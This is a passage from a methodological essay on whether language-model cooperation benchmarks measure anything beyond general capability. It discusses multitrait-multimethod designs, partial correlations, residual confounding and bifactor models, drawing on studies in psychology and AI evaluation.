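The same test could be run on HiddenBench, a set of group tasks in which each agent holds different facts. A researcher would need scores for the same models on HiddenBench, several reasoning benchmarks and several other cooperation benchmarks. Desai and colleagues have released their models' scores, so only the scores on the other cooperation benchmarks would be missing. If HiddenBench correlated at 0.70 on average with the reasoning benchmarks and at 0.45 with the other cooperation benchmarks, the difference of 0.25 would suggest that HiddenBench was mainly a reasoning test.

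Unreliable comparison tests could produce a positive difference by themselves. Suppose HiddenBench had a reliability of 0.9 and a true correlation of 0.6 with both the reasoning benchmarks and the other cooperation benchmarks. If the reasoning benchmarks had a reliability of 0.95 and the other cooperation benchmarks had a reliability of 0.5, the observed correlations would be about 0.55 and 0.40. The difference of 0.15 matches BBQ's, even though HiddenBench would be equally close to both groups. Researchers would have to correct for reliability before relabelling any benchmark.

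The result also depends on which comparison tests are chosen. HiddenBench tests how well agents pool information, while a prisoner's dilemma mostly reflects willingness to cooperate. If most of the comparison tests were economic games, a good test of cooperative ability could fail validation only because it did not measure willingness.

### Automated judges and self-description

Many cooperation tests with open-ended conversation need a judge, and human judges are expensive. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, compared three ways of measuring the same five traits, including verbosity, boldness and guardedness (how cautious a model is). The 25 models answered a questionnaire about themselves and wrote 2,500 replies to ordinary requests. A panel of three language models rated all the replies, and 151 people rated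 a sample of 300.

Averaged over the five traits, the human and automated ratings correlated at 0.51 across models, which is moderately good convergence. The models' self-descriptions correlated with the human ratings at only 0.09. For guardedness, that correlation was −0.14, even though people could see stable differences in the trait.

For responsiveness, meaning how far a model adapts to and engages with the user, self-description correlated with the automated ratings at 0.53 and with the human ratings at 0.18. Someone who had only the questionnaire and the automated judges would have concluded that two independent methods agreed. Contreras treats the difference as suggestive, since the sample was small and the difference was only just significant (*p* = 0.04) without correction for the number of traits tested. The models' self-descriptions may match the automated ratings more closely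 because the judges and the models had similar training and picked up the same idea of a good assistant.

The judges were also biased towards length. Their verbosity ratings correlated with word count at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for the human raters. Correcting for length would not remove every shared bias, though, because the link between self-description and the judges' responsiveness ratings remained after controlling for length and formatting.

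Asking one judge to mark cooperation and reasoning from the same transcript could also create a halo effect that inflates the correlation between the two marks. In one of the data sets that Campbell and Fiske reanalysed, observers rated people's popularity and their "expansiveness", or how many others they liked, as part of a single task. The two ratings correlated at 0.84 in one setting and 0.73 in another. When the scores came from separate tasks, the correlations were 0.47 and 0.32.

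### A matrix for cooperation

Nobody seems to have published a completed multitrait-multimethod matrix for cooperation. None of the eight results from a search for preprints from June 2025 onwards contained one, but one search isn't enough to show that no such study exists.

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* covers 38 games and 826,990 decisions, and could supply the games for a multitrait-multimethod study. However, it has five trials per condition for 16 of the models and only one for the nine frontier models, so the strongest models have the noisiest scores. In *Coordinates of Capability*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) propose a multitrait-multimethod framework for language models in general. They arrange nine existing measures by trait and method, but no method appears under more than one trait, so their table cannot show whether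 scores depend more on the method than on the trait.

The design can work in other fields with enough cases. *EviDial* (2026), a study of depression assessment, assessed nine symptoms under each of five protocols for 560 participants. Scores for the same symptom under different protocols correlated at 0.738, compared with 0.309 for different symptoms under the same protocol. The study warns that these correlations alone do not confirm construct validity.

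A study of cooperation could use the four constructs and five methods proposed in the table below, which gives an example of a score for each combination.

| Method | Cooperative ability | Cooperative disposition | Reasoning | Risk-taking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic games | Matching a partner's choice when both want to match | Giving when keeping pays more | Beating a fixed program in a competitive game | Choosing gambles over certain sums |
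| Simulated worlds | Acting with a partner at the right moment | Cleaning the river while others harvest | Planning a long task alone | Taking a richer but more dangerous route |
| Split-information tasks | Pooling facts when everyone gains from it | Volunteering facts when withholding pays | Answering with all the facts | Answering before hearing from every partner |
| Judged dialogue | Clearing up a partner's misunderstanding | Offering help that nobody asked for | Making sound arguments | Recommending uncertain plans |
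| Self-report | Questions about working with others | Questions about sharing | Questions about solving problems | Questions about taking chances |

Each model would have 20 scores, which would give 190 pairwise correlations across models. The two scores share a construct in 40 of these, a method in 30, and neither in the other 120.

The design includes risk-taking because Campbell and Fiske advise including constructs that should be independent of one another. They discuss a study of mechanical and electrical knowledge in which a general factor accounted for an estimated 61% of the systematic variance. Without constructs that should be unrelated, researchers could not tell whether that factor was a real shared skill or came from features common to all the tests, such as multiple-choice answers. If risk-taking correlated strongly with reasoning and cooperation under every method, the researchers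 would have reason to suspect their methods.

Self-report would probably do badly, given Contreras's results, but it is easy to include. Human raters should score a sample of the dialogues, and different judges should score cooperation and reasoning, using different conversations for each. The models should also face the same partners in every method, not copies of themselves.

Games have their own method variance. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) corrected its first release after rechecking the raw responses of the seven models it tested. It warns that models with hidden reasoning may reach their output limit before they answer. If a scoring program recorded the missing answer as a refusal to cooperate, it would rate the model as selfish when the model had only run out of space.

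The choice of models matters as much as the choice of tests. The sample should include models from as many developers as possible, with similar release dates, and researchers should calculate confidence intervals by resampling whole model families. They should also repeat each test with varied wording and payoffs to estimate reliability. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* (Marsh, Guo and colleagues, 2026) updates Campbell and Fiske's rules by correcting every correlation for measurement error and testing each comparison for statistical significance. But its example uses data on 18,047 students, and a few dozen models could not support the same analysis for 20 combinations of construct and method.

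The researchers should state what would count as failure before they collect the data. If cooperation scores from different methods did not agree beyond chance in a sample large enough to detect agreement, they should not report a single cooperation score. If the scores agreed with one another no better than with reasoning scores from other methods, the matrix would support the sceptic, although subtracting general capability might still reveal a signal specific to cooperation. If cooperation by judged dialogue agreed more with reasoning by judged dialogue than with cooperation in games, the judged score would reflect the judge more than cooperation. If the intervals are too wide to tell these cases apart, the researchers should conclude that the study was too small.

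### One construct or several

If a benchmark disagrees with the others, its builder can object that "cooperation" covers several constructs. Sharing food, keeping a promise and pooling evidence may have little to do with one another, so two good tests could disagree. Campbell and Fiske include this among the possible explanations when two methods fail to agree: neither method measures the trait, only one does, or the trait is "not a functional unity". Desai and colleagues similarly do not treat weak agreement among safety benchmarks as proof that the benchmarks are poorly constructed. They mention the Apgar score for newborns, which adds up five signs that need not correlate with one another.

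This objection can excuse any result, because if every benchmark measures its own kind of cooperation, no disagreement with another benchmark can count against it. The physicist Percy Bridgman took an extreme version of this position in 1927, arguing that each set of measuring operations defines a separate concept. Campbell and Fiske replied that psychology needed at least some convergence between distinct methods, because with only one method nobody can tell the trait's effect on scores from the method's.

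Freiesleben offers a way to make the objection testable. He defends the *nomological network*, which Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed in 1955. It defines a construct by its expected relations to other constructs and to things people can observe. Reasoning, for example, should show up in tasks such as continuing number sequences and should correlate with working memory. Researchers write down the network before they build the tests. Otherwise they risk *construct underrepresentation*, where a test covers only the part of the construct that was easy to test.

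Freiesleben prefers this to two rival accounts. The psychologist Denny Borsboom holds that a test is valid only if the construct exists and causes the scores, but it is unclear what it would mean for reasoning to exist as an attribute inside a language model. Samuel Messick and Michael Kane focus on whether the evidence supports the conclusions people draw from a score. Freiesleben thinks their approach gives too little guidance on what the construct is.

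For cooperation, a network might predict that cooperative ability correlates with reasoning and with understanding what others know, while disposition correlates with trust but not with reasoning. It might also treat bargaining as a separate construct. The benchmark's builder could then say in advance which tests should agree with it and which should not. Weak agreement with another test would be a problem only if the network placed that test close to the benchmark, so weak agreement with a bargaining test would not be.

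Researchers could still redraw the network whenever a prediction failed. Borsboom objects that few, if any, terms in psychology have a unique place in such a network. Freiesleben replies that the networks psychologists use are too simple, and that richer ones are possible because language models are easy to test. But every added construct adds predictions. Six constructs have 15 pairwise relations, and researchers would have to test them all on the same few dozen related models.

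## Subtracting general capability from a cooperation score

A cooperation benchmark whose scores correlate strongly with reasoning test scores might still measure something else to a small degree. To check, researchers can subtract the part of each score that general capability predicts and study the remainder, called the residual. The sceptic's third premise is that the residual contains nothing reliable.

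### Residuals and partial correlation

The usual method, linear regression, fits a straight line to the models' scores:

predicted cooperation = a + b × capability

The regression uses the values of *a* and *b* that minimize the sum of squared differences between actual and predicted scores. A model's residual is its actual score minus its predicted score. Suppose the line predicts a cooperation score of 40% for a model with a capability of 50, and adds 0.8 percentage points for each additional point of capability. A model with a capability of 60 then has a predicted score of 48%. If it scores 55%, its residual is +7 percentage points, so it did better than its capability predicts.

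If cooperation and capability scores correlate at *r*, regressing out capability leaves 1 − r² of the variance in cooperation scores, or 36% when *r* is 0.80.

The *partial correlation* between two benchmarks is the correlation between their residuals. For cooperation benchmarks *x* and *y* and a capability index *z*, it is

(r_xy − r_xz × r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²))

The product r_xz × r_yz is the correlation that *x* and *y* would have if they shared nothing except what the index measures. Suppose the two benchmarks correlate at 0.70 and each correlates at 0.80 with the index. The index alone would produce a correlation of 0.80 × 0.80, or 0.64, which leaves 0.06. Dividing by 0.36 gives a partial correlation of 0.17. Most of the agreement between the benchmarks comes from capability, but a little of it seems to come from something else, which may or may not be cooperation.

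With 30 independent models, the 95% interval around a partial correlation of 0.17 runs from −0.21 to 0.50. A study would need about 140 independent models for a correlation of that size to be statistically significant.

### An imperfect capability index

The calculation also assumes that the index measures general capability without error. Controlling for a variable that is measured with error can leave some of its effect in place, a problem called *residual confounding*. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate this with simulated data on ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, which both rise in hot weather. Over 120 days, the two correlated at 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature brought the correlation to −0.02, but controlling for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability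 of 0.40, reduced it only to 0.33. When they ran the simulation 10,000 times, controlling for these ratings left a significant but spurious link in 92% of the runs.

Measurement error in a capability index can create the same kind of false signal. If the index's reliability is 0.9, a correlation of 0.80 with the index implies a correlation of 0.80/√0.9, or 0.84, with capability itself. Capability alone would then produce a correlation of about 0.71 between the two benchmarks, slightly more than the 0.70 observed. The partial correlation becomes (0.70 − 0.711)/(1 − 0.711), or about −0.04, so the apparent cooperation signal disappears.

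| Reliability of the index | Correlation of each benchmark with capability itself | Partial correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.17 |
| 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.08 |
| 0.90 | 0.84 | −0.04 |
| 0.85 | 0.87 | −0.21 |

A capability index is probably less reliable for this purpose than repeating it would suggest. An index made of many tests may give nearly the same result twice, but a different, equally reasonable set of tests would rank the models somewhat differently. That disagreement also counts as error, because the researcher wants to remove general capability, not just performance on one set of tests.

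Adding models doesn't remove the bias caused by the index's errors. In the example, those errors would produce a partial correlation of 0.17 in a sample of any size, and with 591 models it would be highly significant. Westfall and Yarkoni calculated the rate of false positives for several combinations of sample size, reliability and correlation. With a reliability of 0.4, the rate was 12% for 30 cases and 76% for 30,000, even though the correlations in the larger sample were much weaker. The index's errors would be a bigger problem than chance with a few thousand models, but not with a few dozen.

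### Choices that change the answer

The result also depends on which measure of capability the researcher subtracts. *SkillEval* (2026) estimates how well language models have mastered particular skills, then checks whether the estimates predict accuracy on new questions that need those skills. The partial correlation between estimates and accuracy averaged 0.35 over 41 skills after subtracting each model's overall accuracy, 0.135 after subtracting its accuracy on each of five benchmarks, and 0.021 after subtracting its accuracy on 38 narrower subtasks.

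*SkillEval* also includes a placebo test, which randomly reassigned the new questions to skills within each benchmark and repeated the first calculation. The result was still 0.22, so much of the 0.35 had nothing to do with which skill a question needed. A cooperation study could run a similar test by treating random pairs of ordinary benchmarks as "cooperation" tests and checking how often their partial correlation matches that of the real cooperation tests.

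Subtracting only the effect of model size from a cooperation score would leave a lot of general capability in the remainder. *CogBattery* (2026) gave 54 models a set of cognitive tasks and found that the first principal component correlated at 0.797 with the logarithm of parameter count. Subtracting the effect of size from every task score lowered that component's share of the variance only from 39% to 27%. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, subtracting size lowered the first component's variance from 11.70 to 9.34 and produced marginal evidence for a sixth factor beyond the five in the raw scores.

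A control can also be too similar to what a benchmark is meant to measure. *Benchmarking Multilingual Document Understanding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests 45 models that can read images. Scores on its tasks correlated at 0.66 on average, and at 0.09 after the researchers controlled for each model's average on the remaining tasks. They conclude that performance on one task predicts little about performance on another once they remove "model quality". But the remaining tasks also test document reading, so controlling for their average would also remove any general skill at reading documents. Subtracting a model's average across several cooperation benchmarks would remove cooperation in the same way.

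Many capability indexes include some tests that resemble cooperation benchmarks. The data behind Epoch AI's index include agentic tests such as The Agent Company and OSWorld. The Artificial Analysis index, which the herding study used as its capability score, includes τ²-Bench, a successor to the test in which a model helps a simulated customer. If nothing is left of a cooperation score after subtracting such an index, the cooperation benchmark may be redundant because the index already measures some cooperation. A researcher could check this by repeating the analysis with the agentic tests removed from the index.

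A linear regression can also leave a false cooperation signal when scores don't rise linearly with capability. Suppose five models have capabilities of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and score 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 on each of two cooperation benchmarks. Capability determines every score, so nothing should remain after subtracting it. But a straight line fits these scores badly and leaves residuals of 2, −0.6, −2.2, −1.8 and 2.6 on both benchmarks. The partial correlation is therefore 1, which looks like a shared cooperation signal but comes entirely from fitting a line to a curve. Floor effects make such curves likely.

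Replacing scores with ranks solves this problem, because all three orderings are the same and the residuals are zero. With ranks, however, a model far ahead of the others counts the same as one barely ahead, and when many models have nearly equal scores, tiny chance differences can move a model several places.

Researchers can also subtract release date, which would remove trends that affect both cooperation benchmarks but that the capability index misses, such as a change in how developers train models to respond to instructions. However, if developers have made newer models less willing to cooperate, subtracting date would remove that real difference too. Date can't replace the capability index, since most of the general factor remained after Krakauer adjusted for date.

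Krakauer also warns against subtracting one general factor calculated from models of all periods. The factor's weights on the benchmarks change as new models arrive, so a single factor subtracts too much from some scores and too little from others. The alternative is a separate factor for each period, but the periods Krakauer compares contain only seven or eight models each.

Each extra control also widens the confidence interval. With *k* controls, the standard error of Fisher's *z* is about 1/√(n − k − 3). With 13 models and only capability as a control, a partial correlation must exceed about 0.57 to be significant. Adding release date raises this threshold to 0.60, and also controlling for which of five companies made each model raises it to about 0.75.

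*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) tested whether common-sense scores predicted performance on other tasks, using rank-based partial correlations that controlled for model size, model family and scores on other benchmarks. None of the correlations stayed significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The paper does not conclude that the common-sense tests are redundant, because it had few models relative to the number of controls. In a separate analysis, common-sense scores improved some predictions for model families left out of the fitting.

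### Noise and replication

Subtracting general capability from a cooperation score removes much of the real variation between models but none of the random error in the cooperation score. Random error therefore makes up a larger share of the residual than of the original score. Weighing a letter by standing on a bathroom scale with and without it has the same problem, because an error small enough to ignore in your own weight is much larger than the weight of the letter.

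If the capability index is free of error, the reliability of the residual is

(reliability of the score − r²) / (1 − r²)

where *r* is the score's correlation with the index.

| Reliability of the cooperation score | Residual's reliability if r = 0.60 | Residual's reliability if r = 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.17 |

If two benchmarks each have a reliability of 0.85 and correlate at 0.80 with the index, their residuals have a reliability of 0.58. Even if the true residuals were identical, the partial correlation would be only about 0.58. Noise in the cooperation scores therefore makes a real signal easy to miss. It cannot create the false signal in the earlier example, because it shrinks a partial correlation towards zero, while noise in the index shifts it away from its true value.

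The residual left after subtracting general capability can be reliable without measuring cooperation. It includes the effects of everything that makes the benchmark unusual, such as long instructions, a strict answer format or a judge that favors polite replies. Like Epoch AI's "Claudiness" component, it may also reflect which company made a model.

Before calling a residual "cooperation", researchers should check that it correlates with the residual from a second cooperation benchmark run on the same models, preferably one with a different format and scoring. A version of the first benchmark with new questions would not be enough. A test that shares the first benchmark's format but involves no partner would also help. If the residual correlates as strongly with that test as with the second benchmark, format is a better explanation than cooperation.

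A residual correlation that recurs across periods can be misleading when the capability factor comes from the same few benchmarks. Krakauer examined six pairs of benchmarks in two periods and found that four pairs had residual correlations with the same sign both times, which he treats as a genuine trade-off between skills. But all four correlations were negative, and subtracting the benchmarks' own first component tends to make residual correlations negative by arithmetic alone. Calculating the factor from separate benchmarks would avoid this problem.

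### The over-control objection

Cooperating well often means working out what a partner knows, planning around it and explaining the plan clearly. If reasoning is part of cooperating, subtracting general capability removes some of what the benchmark was meant to measure. Similarly, adjusting basketball players' points for height could rank a short guard above a tall centre who scores more, because the adjustment removes an advantage that helps win games.

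Correlations between benchmark scores can't show whether subtracting reasoning ability from a cooperation score removes a distortion or part of the ability to cooperate. *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors* gives the example of controlling for sodium intake when studying how food intake affects blood pressure. If sodium separately affects both, researchers should remove its influence. If eating more raises blood pressure partly by increasing sodium intake, removing sodium's influence hides part of the effect. Both situations produce the same correlations and lead to the same statistical test.

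Subtracting general capability from a cooperation score leaves a residual that shows whether the cooperation benchmark adds information beyond the model's capability score. This is a narrower question than how well the model cooperates, and the answer doesn't depend on whether the subtracted part was contamination or real cooperative ability.

This reply seems right, but it limits what either side can conclude. If the residual is pure noise, the sceptic can say that the benchmark is redundant, but not that cooperative ability doesn't exist or that developers couldn't train it separately. The benchmark's builder can't present the residual as a purer measure of cooperation. For example, the regression line from the start of this section predicts a score of 16% for a model with a capability of 20 and 72% for one with a capability of 90. If they actually score 30% and 65%, their residuals are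 +14 and −7, but anyone choosing a partner for the benchmark's tasks should still pick the stronger model.

The objection is less serious for cooperative disposition, which depends less on reasoning, so subtracting capability should remove less of it.

### A parallel case in creativity research

The closest parallel to a full test of this kind comes from research on creativity, which psychologists have also had to distinguish from intelligence. *AGC-Bench* (Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) combined 67 text-based creativity tests, scored 83 models on them, and grouped the results into six domains, including humour, storytelling and scientific ideas. In one test, the model lists ten words as different from each other as possible. A single factor accounted for 81.5% of the variance across the six domains, and the domains' loadings on it ranged from 0.87 to 0.94. The researchers call this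 factor *C*, by analogy with *g*.

Their appendix lists "capability confounding" as a threat to this result, meaning that *C* might just be general capability under another name. To check, they subtracted one thing from each domain score, which was accuracy on 500 letter-string puzzles. In an ordinary puzzle of this kind, *abcd* changes to *abce*, and the model must apply the same change to *ijkl*. The researchers used shuffled alphabets and symbols so that models couldn't rely on memorised patterns. They chose these puzzles as a test of fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems without relying on knowledge. After the subtraction, the first factor still accounted for 76.8% of the variance in the 82 models that had puzzle scores. (The main text and the appendix disagree on a measure of how consistent the domains remained, 0.91 or 0.94.)

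Beaty and colleagues conclude that *C* is not the same thing as fluid reasoning. That is a fair reading if the puzzles measure fluid reasoning well, but the check provides little evidence about general capability. A first factor that explains 81.5% of the variance implies an average correlation of about 0.78 between the domains. Puzzle scores correlate at 0.53 with the overall creativity score, or about 0.48 with each domain. Subtracting them should therefore lower the average correlation between domains to about 0.71 and the factor's share to about 76%, which almost exactly matches the observed results.

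The same drop would have occurred if *C* were only general capability and the puzzles loaded about 0.55 on it, which is plausible for a single type of puzzle. The builder of a cooperation benchmark could likewise subtract one narrow reasoning test, find that most of the common factor remains, and learn almost nothing about whether that factor is cooperation.

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index was available as a broader control. Across 74 of the models, its rank correlation with the creativity score is 0.77, although another part of the appendix gives 0.69. Beaty and colleagues report the relationship but don't subtract the index. They prefer the puzzles because the index mixes reasoning with knowledge and maths, no longer separates the best models well, and doesn't cover every model. The first reason makes sense for testing *C* against fluid reasoning, but a test against general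 capability needs that mixture.

A rough calculation suggests that the factor would have passed this stronger test. With the index subtracted, it should still explain about 64% of the variance if the rank correlation is right, or about 71% with the ordinary correlation of 0.67. If the index had a reliability of only 0.9, the 64% would fall to about 60%. So the six domains probably share something that the index misses, but it could be fluent writing or a habit of following instructions closely.

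Two other checks offer evidence about what that something is. In the 40 datasets that formulas score, one factor accounted for 73.6% of the variance, compared with 85.5% in the 23 that language models judge. The judges may therefore strengthen the factor, but they can't be its only source. The researchers also told 18 models to "be creative" instead of "be effective", and scores rose by 1.40 standard deviations of the models' individual changes. Switching on reasoning in ten other models raised scores by only 0.34. General capability can't explain a change within one model, so this is better evidence than the subtraction. However, it comes from five separate tasks, and their ranking of models correlates at only 0.56 with the main benchmark's.

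Finally, the researchers tested whether models with higher creativity scores also judged creative work more like humans do, using 1,862 human-rated responses from other studies. The correlation was 0.66, and it fell to 0.34 after controlling for the tests of reasoning and knowledge. With 74 independent models and two controls, the 95% confidence interval for the partial correlation would run from about 0.12 to 0.53. The result is encouraging, but noisy controls can leave a partial correlation like this even when the creativity score adds nothing beyond general capability, as in the ice-cream example.

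## Bifactor models: a general factor and a cooperation factor together

Subtracting a capability index from cooperation scores treats the index as exact, so errors in the index can be mistaken for cooperation. A bifactor model estimates general capability and a narrower cooperation factor together from one table of scores, so it needs no ready-made index. It also keeps the error in each benchmark separate from both factors.

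### The equation and an example

Suppose researchers have put every benchmark on a scale with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. A bifactor model then describes a language model's score on a cooperation benchmark as

score = λ_g × g + λ_c × c + e

where *g* is the language model's level on the general capability factor and *c* is its level on a cooperation factor. The two λs are the benchmark's loadings, and *e* is error, which includes anything peculiar to that benchmark. Reasoning benchmarks follow the same equation with a reasoning factor in place of *c*, and so on for each group of benchmarks. Statisticians call these narrower factors *specific factors*. In the standard version they are uncorrelated with *g* and with one another, so *c* contains only what the cooperation benchmarks share beyond general capability.

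Researchers decide in advance which benchmarks belong to which group. Software then estimates the loadings that best reproduce the observed correlations. For example, a study might use nine benchmarks, three each for cooperation, reasoning and knowledge, with every benchmark loading 0.8 on *g* and 0.4 on its own group's factor. Benchmarks from different groups share only *g*, so they correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Benchmarks from the same group also share a specific factor, so they correlate at 0.64 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.80. The gap of 0.16 is the only evidence for a cooperation factor. Without the reasoning and knowledge benchmarks, a researcher would see three correlations of 0.80, which a single factor explains perfectly.

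Suppose a developer adds up the three cooperation scores. Each shared factor moves all three scores in the same direction, so it contributes the square of its summed loadings to the variance of the total. The errors are independent, so they contribute only the sum of their variances.

| Source of variance | Calculation | Share of the summed score |
|---|---|---|
| General capability | (3 × 0.8)² = 5.76 | 74% |
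| Cooperation factor | (3 × 0.4)² = 1.44 | 18% |
| Error | 3 × 0.20 = 0.60 | 8% |

The general factor's share, 0.74 here, is called *omega hierarchical*. Ranking language models by this sum would mostly rank them by general capability. Adding more cooperation benchmarks of the same quality would reduce the error but could never raise the cooperation factor's share above 20%.

Omega hierarchical also depends on which scores are summed. For the total of all nine benchmarks it is 0.89, and the cooperation factor accounts for only 2.5% of the variance. Ilić and Gignac's figure of 0.94 is for an overall total of this kind, so it provides little evidence about whether one group of benchmarks measures anything beyond the general factor.

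If a researcher could measure capability perfectly and subtract it from the summed cooperation score, 71% of what remained would be cooperation and 29% would be error. The bifactor model doesn't need a perfect measure, because it estimates *g* from the agreement among many benchmarks and puts each benchmark's errors in a separate term, *e*. With enough benchmarks, two tests that share only capability should have loadings near zero on the cooperation factor. But the model can't correct for a narrow choice of benchmarks. If all the ordinary benchmarks tested maths, *c* might reflect reading comprehension rather than cooperation.

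### Letting ordinary benchmarks define the general factor

The general factor in a standard bifactor model is whatever all the groups have in common, so its meaning depends on which benchmarks are used. For example, if the reasoning group included tests in which a model helps a simulated customer, *g* would capture part of any cooperative skill that would otherwise be in *c*.

The *S-1 bifactor model* fixes the meaning of the general factor in advance by having one group of tests, the reference group, load only on that factor. Every other group also loads on its own specific factor, so S groups have S-1 specific factors. The specific factors may correlate with one another but not with the general factor.

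This suits the sceptic's question. If ordinary capability benchmarks are the reference group, the general factor is by definition what those benchmarks measure, and the cooperation factor is what the cooperation benchmarks share beyond it. The cooperation factor is much like a residual with measurement error removed.

The result depends on the reference group, though. If it contained only the three reasoning benchmarks from the example, the same correlations would give each cooperation benchmark a loading of 0.72 on the general factor and 0.54 on the cooperation factor. The cooperation factor would then account for 33% of the variance in the summed cooperation score instead of 18%. Reasoning benchmarks measure reasoning as well as *g*, so the factor they define doesn't fully match general capability, and some capability ends up in the cooperation factor. A reference group that mixes many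 kinds of capability test would reduce this problem.

### A cooperation factor in people

In *Does Cooperation in the Laboratory Reflect the Operation of a Broad Trait?* (2018), McAuliffe, Forster and colleagues used an S-1 model to study whether people who share money in one economic game have a general tendency to cooperate. They recruited 276 people, mostly students. In the Dictator Game, a player receives a small sum and decides how much to give to an anonymous stranger. In the Trust Game, one player sends money to another, the experimenters triple it, and the recipient decides how much to send back.

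Each participant made six decisions as dictator, six as sender and six as recipient. The repetition matters because an S-1 model needs at least three scores for each specific factor. An earlier study of 576 people claimed to find a "cooperative phenotype", but its participants played each game only once, so its data could not support such a model.

A single factor fitted the 18 decisions badly, with an RMSEA of 0.163, compared with 0.034 for the S-1 model. RMSEA measures misfit, and researchers usually want it below about 0.06. An S-1 model fits equally well whichever group is the reference, so McAuliffe and colleagues had to choose the reference on other grounds. They chose the money that recipients returned to define the general factor, because norms of both fairness and reciprocity call for sending some back.

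They then compared this factor with questionnaires about the participants, filled in by the participants themselves and by their friends or relatives. They repeated the comparison with decisions from a second session at least a week later, when 200 participants returned.

| Trait | First session, self-report | First session, peers | Second session, self-report | Second session, peers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
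| Altruism | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Trust | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Trustworthiness | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.24 |

In the first session, every correlation except the 0.14 was statistically significant. The correlations are modest, but giving in the Dictator Game alone, which researchers often treat as a measure of altruism, correlated with altruism even less, at 0.04 or below.

In the second session, only the 0.24 was significant, and it fell to 0.08 when the researchers added the specific factors. The smaller sample may explain some of the change, but probably not the drop from 0.21 to 0.00 for self-reported trust. McAuliffe and colleagues suggest that people shared out of habit at first, then learned that generosity in the laboratory did not improve their reputation. The S-1 model still fitted well in the second session, with an RMSEA of 0.045, so the fit did not show that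 the factor had lost most of its connection with behaviour elsewhere.

Language models may resemble the practised participants more than the new ones, since their training text probably contains many descriptions of these games. If so, a cooperation factor from economic games could be stable but reveal little about how a model works with others. The study also included no intelligence test, so it doesn't show that a cooperation factor is distinct from general ability.

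### Bifactor models of language-model scores

No published bifactor model seems to include a cooperation benchmark. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel et al., 2026) is the closest large study. It includes more than 4,000 language models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking on Hugging Face, and uses their answers to questions from six benchmarks, which cover maths, science, general knowledge, following instructions and two kinds of reasoning.

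The researchers repeatedly drew samples of questions and fitted six structures to the answers. They scored each structure on how well it predicted answers held back from the fitting, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Structure | RMSEA (lower is better) | Accuracy on held-back answers |
|---|---|---|
| Separate, unrelated factor for each benchmark | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| One general factor | 0.06 | 0.90 |
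| Benchmark factors that depend on a general factor | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Correlated benchmark factors | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| Bifactor | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Bifactor with correlated specific factors | 0.04 | 0.77 |

The most flexible model fitted the data best but predicted held-out answers much worse than the ordinary bifactor model, a typical sign of overfitting. Hardy and colleagues therefore prefer the ordinary bifactor model. However, the model with unrelated factors predicted held-out answers equally well, so good prediction alone doesn't establish that a general factor exists.

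In a further analysis, the general factor rose steadily with model size, while the factor specific to instruction-following was barely related to size and depended much more on training choices, such as whether the developer had tuned the model to follow a chat format. A cooperation factor might likewise reflect a developer's training choices, as Epoch AI's "Claudiness" component seems to.

Another way to handle the effect of scale is to include the size of the language models in the factor analysis. Ryan Kearns does this in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, using scores for 4,395 language models from the same leaderboard on 19 BIG-Bench Hard tasks, which include spotting sarcasm and tracking shuffled objects. Kearns's "structured capabilities" model has five factors that may correlate, and each depends partly on the logarithm of the parameter count. It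 has no general factor, so it is not a bifactor model.

An ordinary factor analysis of the same scores produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variance the tasks shared. In the structured model, the two largest factors accounted for 41% and 36%. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was only a proxy for scale, and that Ilić and Gignac's general factor is too.

But besides adding size, Kearns changed how the model relates scores to ability. Ordinary factor analysis assumes a straight line, which Kearns replaced with an S-shaped curve from item response theory. This is a set of methods for analysing exams that accounts for each question's difficulty, how sharply it separates strong from weak candidates, and the chance of guessing correctly. So item response theory is part of the structured model rather than an alternative to it. When Kearns used the curve without size,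 the three largest factors had 41%, 37% and 14% of the shared variance, compared with 41%, 36% and 14% when size was included. The curve, rather than size, seems to have broken up the dominant factor. A general factor could also still exist in the correlations among the five factors.

Including size improved two measures of fit that penalise complexity, but slightly worsened the RMSEA, from 0.062 to 0.068. Kearns also hid each task in turn and predicted each language model's score on it from that model's estimated capabilities. For the top-scoring fifth of language models, the structured model's average error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for a method based on principal components. The difference was not statistically significant, and about 70% of it came from a single task.

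### Good fit from the wrong model

A bifactor model has more adjustable parameters than most of its rivals. For the nine benchmarks in the example, it has 18 loadings, while a model with three correlated factors needs only nine loadings and three correlations. The extra parameters help it fit both real and chance patterns in the data, so a better fit is weak evidence for it. *Are Fit Indices Used to Test Psychopathology Structure Biased?*, which concerns models of mental illness, notes that simulations in several areas of psychology have found fit measures biased towards bifactor models.

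Bonifay, Cai and colleagues stress that researchers can use fit to choose between models only if the models are equally able to fit arbitrary data. They describe a study in which Bader and Moshagen tested this ability by fitting common factor structures to three million randomly generated covariance matrices.

In a related check on their leaderboard data, Hardy and colleagues assigned questions to benchmarks at random and refitted the structures. The flexible ones could still fit well. As with partial correlations, researchers could run a similar placebo test on a cooperation factor by labelling random sets of ordinary benchmarks as cooperation benchmarks.

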